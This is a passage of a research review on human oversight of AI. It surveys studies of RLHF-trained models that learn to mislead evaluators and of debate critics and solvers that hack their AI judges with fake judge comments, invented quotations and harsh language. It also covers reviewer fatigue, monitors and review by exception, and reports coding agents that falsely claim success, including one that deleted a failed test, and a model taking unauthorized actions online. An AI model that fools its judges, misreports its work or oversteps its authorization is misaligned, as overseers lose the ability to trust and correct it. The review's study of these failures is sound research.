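Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last ten recordings, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first judgments hadn't become significantly less accurate, but they lost confidence in them faster than they lost trust in the AI. When there are only two options, anyone who notices that an AI is always wrong can get the right answer by choosing the opposite. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 reported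 it when asked directly about changes.

The trial was small and used isolated recordings, so it doesn't show that judging first is harmful in general. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which judging first reduced overreliance on AI.

First judgments could also be useful even if people later abandon them. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time, and the physician's errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, the two disagree on 30% of recordings. When the AI is always wrong, they disagree on 75%. A hospital that tracked the disagreement rate could notice the malfunction even if no physician did. This works only if people can do the task reasonably well alone. If they could only guess, they would disagree with the AI half the time, however accurate it was.

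### AI-written critiques

The best evidence that AI help can improve people's judgment comes from experiments in which the AI points out flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts when they had critiques from a model. They also found flaws that human writers had put in some of the summaries to mislead readers 50% more often.

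Even here, people partly replaced their own searching with the model's. For every 100 flaws that unaided people found, assisted people found about 150, of which about 100 came from the model's critiques and only about 50 from their own reading. The total still improved, and people could check each critique against a short text.

OpenAI later tested this on programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in AI-written code. They hired experienced programmers to plant subtle bugs, and CriticGPT caught more of these than other programmers from the same pool, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Programmers who worked from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did on its own.

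The programmers and CriticGPT together caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. The programmers often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. This filtering takes judgment and makes the reviews more useful, but it does little about bugs that CriticGPT misses. Saunders and colleagues identified a related limit. Their measurements suggested that even large models may have information about flaws that they don't put into words.

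These results are compatible with the evidence of deference, because a critique gives people a specific claim to check, while a complete answer gives them a reason to stop looking. People could confirm the flaws in the case of Jan Leike's software bugs, but when they can't, they may defer to the critic instead.

### Evidence and feedback

AI can also collect evidence without giving an answer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on 1,918 AI-written sentences that people had to check for accuracy. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

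Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the people checking those sentences could also see the search results and quotes the AI had found. When they saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. The evidence alone helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. But this benefit disappeared as people gained experience with the task, and help that included the AI's views then made them less accurate.

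This approach also needs a way to tell which questions people should handle. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, so choosing questions by confidence improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks and methods. Even with the best way of choosing questions in each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

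Feedback might teach people when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that gave people feedback on whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do.

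This may be another reason the participants in 2022 did well, since they learned the right answer after every question. Overseers of a system that surpasses every expert can get such feedback only on questions whose answers someone can establish. They could practice on those, but what they learned about when to trust the system would carry over to questions nobody can check only if the system made similar mistakes on both.

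## What happens when AI systems are trained to win human approval

In most of the experiments with human judges, nobody had trained the AI system to win their approval. When a system is trained to do so, even a judge who is accurate on ordinary answers can do badly, because the training can make the judge's rare mistakes common.

### Picking the most convincing answer

Suppose 60% of an AI system's answers are right, 38% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but more convincing than any right answer. The judge rejects only the plainly wrong ones, and so judges 98% of ordinary answers correctly. Now suppose the system writes n answers and submits the most convincing. This answer is right if the batch has at least one right answer and no convincing wrong ones, which has probability

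0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ.

The judge approves unless all n answers are plainly wrong, which has probability 0.38ⁿ. The results are:

| Answers to choose from | Judge approves | Submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 82% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 36% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 13% |

Selecting from a few answers helps because it removes obvious mistakes. After that, each extra answer mainly gives the system another chance to produce a wrong answer that convinces the judge. A developer would need an answer key to know to stop at four answers, because the judge's approvals alone would give no reason to stop.

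In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem and a weaker AI model judged them. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favorite from up to 20 solutions raised approval but lowered accuracy. On colored-grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. The main experiment had only 28 questions, but it shows that selecting for approval can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answers the judge prefers.

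### People judging a trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided the first direct evidence of this problem from tests with human evaluators. They compared small language models before and after training for approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

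The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward came from a model of people's judgments on similar questions, the other from a model of the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were hardly any more correct:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
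|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions.

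The trained models defended wrong answers better, inventing more believable evidence and contradicting themselves less. Their faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs written before training typically failed the first one. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' extra mistakes, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

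The programming result is partly due to the choice of reward. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward matched people's judgments fairly well, but it also directly taught the model that only easy tests counted. The question-answering results are less open to this objection, because both rewards were based on human judgments. Those judgments came from different people than the ones who evaluated the answers, so a new reviewer offers no protection if they make the same kinds of mistakes. The experiments used short time limits and small models, so they don't show how experts with a whole day would do.

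Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The harm therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from training itself.

Later papers describe similar problems with AI judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct, which undermines training a model on its own verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that late in one training run, an AI judge accepted 97% of a set of wrong answers that stopped partway through, almost as often as it accepted complete wrong answers.

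Having a second AI argue the other side doesn't fully protect human judges either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or keep returning to an early framing of the case. These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The effects of the individual changes were too uncertain to tell apart.

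Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way, so the effect may be larger than an average rewrite would produce. But training also selects for what works, usually over many more attempts.

### Judge hacking and varied juries

An AI system is judge hacking when it learns to exploit its judge's predictable errors. A dishonest debater needs only one claim that the judge gets wrong. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

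Suppose each judge is always wrong about 10% of claims. If three judges have the same blind spots, a majority vote is wrong about the same 10%. If their blind spots are independent, at least two of them are wrong about

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of claims. With five judges, the figure is about 0.9%. But a debater who can steer toward any of 100 unrelated claims still has a 94% chance of finding one that fools a majority of three, and a 58% chance with five. Varied juries therefore make judge hacking harder, but a debater with enough choice can still succeed.

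Independence is also hard to get. On a standard measure, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. A correlation of 0.44 reduces nine judges to two, which is about what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports for a panel of AI models. It also finds that established ways of combining the votes can't make up the loss. Among the AI juries that Carro and colleagues tested, discussion helped only panels of varied judges. Human juries may be more varied, but people also have weaknesses in common. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error.

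### Training against an opponent

Supporters of debate hope that an opponent trained alongside the AI system will expose the system's tricks as it learns them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports early support for this. AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

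That experiment measured success by the judge's accuracy. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also measured whether training improved the answers themselves. One copy of a model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticized them, and a weaker model judged. The proposed solutions became more accurate, and they improved more than when the proposer was trained without a critic.

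But the verdicts got much worse. The critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree that a solution seemed correct, then call it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. Solutions could still improve, presumably because the judge remained somewhat more likely to accept better ones. These results come from one set of training runs, which the researchers call "signs-of-life".

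Debate training can therefore improve an AI system while leaving the judge useless. That may be acceptable if developers only want to improve the system, but not if they also rely on the judge's verdict for sign-off.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got better verdicts from an AI judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task well. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

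Without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. It most often did this by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while rewards rose.

With a critic trained at the same time, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed

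(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The gain of two points is small. The stability is more valuable, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although the solver answered partly with capital letters and accusations.

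The evidence is mixed on whether the critic has to learn too. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic prevented the drop in accuracy on programming problems, and that selecting its most effective critiques added almost nothing. But Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing among 20 answers puts much less pressure on the critic than a long training run, which gives a model time to learn how to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger selection might be needed before a better critic helps.

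Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge can limit how well a debate works. When the critic was given the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

### Training for readable answers

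Developers can also reward answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model together:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A helpful prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A sneaky prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool it.

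The sneaky prover's attacks make the verifier harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak reader can follow. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the process also produced a model that was better at fooling people. The method needs problems with known answers to train on, so its use on problems without them depends on whether the helpful prover still writes clearly there.

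Making AI output easier to follow can make it less accurate. The helpful prover gets no credit for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow, so training may steer it away from methods that work but are hard to explain. When Kenton and colleagues required solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than without the requirement and then fell rapidly, possibly because the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. Their 150-word limit on critics has a similar drawback, since some subtle errors take longer to explain.

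### Whether training lowers the ceiling

According to the ceiling argument, selecting for approval favors failures people can't see. Wen and colleagues' results support this for the kind of training they used. In the first version of the question-answering task, evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards, though the model had hardly improved at the task. Training for approval can therefore lower the oversight threshold, so that the same overseers fail against a less capable system.

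This need not happen if the reward depends on correctness itself, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison. Proofs and thorough tests can sometimes provide such a reward, but a few easy tests can miss errors, as a human judge can. Where no such check exists, the method with the best evidence is to train a critic alongside the system, under rules that keep the critic from exploiting the judge. So far that evidence comes from mathematics problems and a judge similar in design to the model it was judging.

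Nobody has yet shown that debate training also protects people. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with a critic and another without, then asking people to find the mistakes in both copies' output. The test would need tasks with known answers and people who had no part in the training. If people caught more of the mistakes made by the copy trained with a critic, that would be much stronger evidence that debate training can keep the threshold from falling than a stable AI judge is.

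## Whether people can keep up with the volume of AI work

Debate, critiques and better training can improve people's judgment only of the work they look at. An overseer may approve bad work because nobody could understand it or because nobody had time to read it. AI systems can produce more work than people have time to read, even if all of it is easy to follow.

In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. An engineer could presumably follow any one of these fixes, but checking them all at half an hour each would take over 400 hours, or about ten working weeks.

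Like Shlegeris, Bodkin and colleagues expect AI companies to run out of time to review AI work before the work becomes too hard for people to understand. They say that researchers on scalable oversight have prepared for the second problem, but they know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Bodkin and colleagues' claim is about the code and experiments used to build AI models. Researchers have already reached the first limit with the models themselves, because they can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does.

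### Code at AI companies

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). For reviewers, though, the eightfold figure matters most, because they have to read the code whether or not it brings much progress.

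Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If reviewing takes a share r of the time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

times faster. Suppose reviewing took 30% of engineers' time in 2024. Even if writing code now took no time at all, they could merge only 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as much without changing how they review. To merge eight times as much in the same hours, they could spend at most 12.5% of the old total on each line, so they would have to cut reviewing time per line by at least 58%. The 30% is only an illustration, but they would have to cut it to some extent if reviewing had taken any share above an eighth.

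An automated Claude reviewer can catch some of the bugs that human reviewers let through. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through. The test doesn't show that the tool could replace human review, because it left out the bugs that people had caught, and the tool might have missed some of those.

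People are also handing over more of the decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. Claude did none of the work entirely without people. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and Claude studied how staff did them and rated how much of each task AI had done. The increase is steep enough that moderate errors in these ratings wouldn't change the overall trend, but people haven't confirmed the exact percentages.

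OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly says that AI writes 80% of the company's code. He describes a turning point in December 2025, when models went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80% (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*). The article warns that much research casts doubt on companies' own figures on AI and productivity.

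Some staff at AI companies say they no longer read the code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that people have "no choice but to ask another astra" (an OpenAI model) to read what the first one produced. Roon thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These remarks show that some researchers have lost track of their work, but they don't show how many.

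### Fewer comments per line

AI companies don't publish figures on how closely people read AI-written code, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at public AI projects on GitHub. Across 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations, they compared changes merged in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those merged from October 2025 to June 2026. For each change that someone other than the author had reviewed, they counted the comments people attached to particular lines within eight weeks, capping the count at 20 per reviewer so that a few long discussions wouldn't dominate.

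| Kind of change | Share reviewed by a person, March 2024 → June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 → June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78.0% → 78.8% | 3.90 → 1.82 |
| AI use detected | none in 2024 → 71.2% | none in 2024 → 1.44 |
| From high-volume accounts | 48.2% → 19.8% | 1.35 → 0.80 |

The last row covers 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes and merged at least 300 in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check whether these accounts used AI.

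People reviewed about the same share of ordinary changes as before, but wrote less than half as many comments per line, mostly because the changes were larger. In the first row, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. One explanation is that reviewers give each change roughly the same amount of attention, however long it is.

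The decline also occurred in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects with laxer habits don't explain it. In those repositories, comments per 1,000 lines fell from 3.95 in March 2024 to 2.11 in June 2026 for changes without detected AI use. The figure for changes with detected AI use was 1.45.

The comparison between AI-written and other changes is less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use from traces such as a tool's signature in the record of a change. They found such traces in 17% of changes by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave none, so some changes in the first row must also contain AI-written code. When they gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors, they found that people reviewed both kinds of change about equally often.

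Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read every line and have nothing to say, perhaps because an AI reviewer has already caught the obvious mistakes. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which people have little reason to read. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, which is fair. They didn't measure whether more bugs got through. Engineers inside AI companies may also behave differently.

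### Approving without looking

Volume also affects how carefully people review individual steps. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and says that people stop paying close attention after a while, which is called approval fatigue. Users can avoid it by turning the requests off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations, or by running the agent in a sealed-off environment, which takes work to maintain. Anthropic's newer alternative uses AI classifiers to make many of these decisions.

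The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most requests are probably harmless. An attentive user could have the same approval rate as one who rejected 7% of requests at random.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session has about four rounds, and in each one Claude takes about ten actions and writes 2,400 words on average. Reading all of that would take ten minutes a round at 240 words a minute, and code usually takes longer to read than prose. Experts get about 3,200 words per round and novices about 600, so the people best able to check the work have the most to read. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* also found that, in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

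Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are badly suited to supervising an AI agent. The user has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and anticipating what might go wrong. When decisions become routine, people make them quickly and by habit, and they find it hard to switch to careful reasoning when a decision needs it.

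Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have no experiment that shows the whole loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these will make the next user less careful. Training would then exploit human judges even if no one set out to persuade them.

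Their remedies include asking for approval less often, grouping related actions for review together, and enforcing breaks. To test whether reviewers are still paying attention, an employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many they catch. Unlike an approval rate, this count would distinguish an attentive user from one who approves at random. But the test needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors will catch anywhere from 6 to 14 out of 20 about 96% of the time, which would make a small decline hard to see. An employer could also check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn, however, that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for good scores instead of reviewing carefully.

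### Skills people stop using

People who don't have time to check AI work can lose the ability to check it. Mitchell and colleagues summarize what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, yet they must still handle the rare cases the system can't, which demand the most skill. An engineer who stops reading code because there is too much of it may later be unable to judge a change that someone brings to their attention, even if they could have judged it before.

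The best experimental evidence is a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which engineers learning a new code library understood it less well if they used AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote the trial's conclusion that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", all of which a reviewer needs. The evidence that these skills decline in experts comes partly from other fields and from self-reports.

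Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions gives some idea of how much skill people need to keep. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. But across all sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came with the step from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be nearly as useful as mastery. This is weak evidence about oversight, because Claude rated both the users' expertise and their success, and finishing a task is different from noticing a hidden flaw in it.

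Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, much as nuclear operators must work a minimum number of shifts to keep their licenses. They reject the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. Nobody has followed overseers of AI agents for long enough to show whether people adapt.

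### Reviewing by exception

One response is review by exception, in which automated checks handle routine work and people look only at unusual or risky cases. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had reached a stage in which people manage only by exception. In the next stage, Claude would start most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands would run at once.

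Automated screening saves reviewers a great deal of time. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions, out of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. Another system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to a person. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time staff, while reading 50 takes one person about a day.

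People then see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so they have to trust AI systems to choose the right ones, just as they would have to trust any other AI judge. Reviewers could test the systems' choices by also reading a random sample of the transcripts the systems didn't send them.

Anthropic uses a similar method to find customers who misuse its models. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude score each conversation, right after responding, on how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, this caught 94% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were high priority and the rest were harmless, Claude would flag 940 of the 1,000 and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would deserve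 urgent attention, so people would still need the scores to decide where to start. The 94% also leaves out anything that both Claude and the stronger classifier missed.

Better summaries could let people follow more work without reading all of it, if the summaries are honest. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organization, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. At that rate, a person who reads 50 reports a day would see about one that was seriously misleading. Automatically checking each summary against the record of what the agent did, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, could catch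 some of these.

Human review can still stop a harmful change, as it did in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls unauthorized actions on the live internet, and a human maintainer stopped a harmful change. One case doesn't show how often maintainers catch such changes, but it is a reason to keep someone in a position to refuse them.

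### Slowing down to the speed of review

People can also limit how much work arrives. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues for this using the example of open-source software. He points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so reviewers could more or less keep up. By February 2026, one project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. If changes arrive faster than people can review them, the queue keeps growing. An excess of ten a day would produce a queue of 2,500 in 250 days, and by then many of the changes would be too out of date to merge.

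Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors, and sometimes stops accepting changes altogether for a while. This protects reviewers' time but turns away some good work. A company could limit its own agents in the same way, but it would risk falling behind its competitors, as would a lab that enforced comprehension audits.

Ronacher doubts that automated review solves the problem. If machines write the code and the most capable ones have already reviewed it, people may just rubber-stamp the results. But he argues that if machines can't be held accountable, people need to be able to understand what machines produce. He says he was already a bottleneck two years earlier, so AI didn't make him one, and he will remain one for as long as he is responsible for the code.
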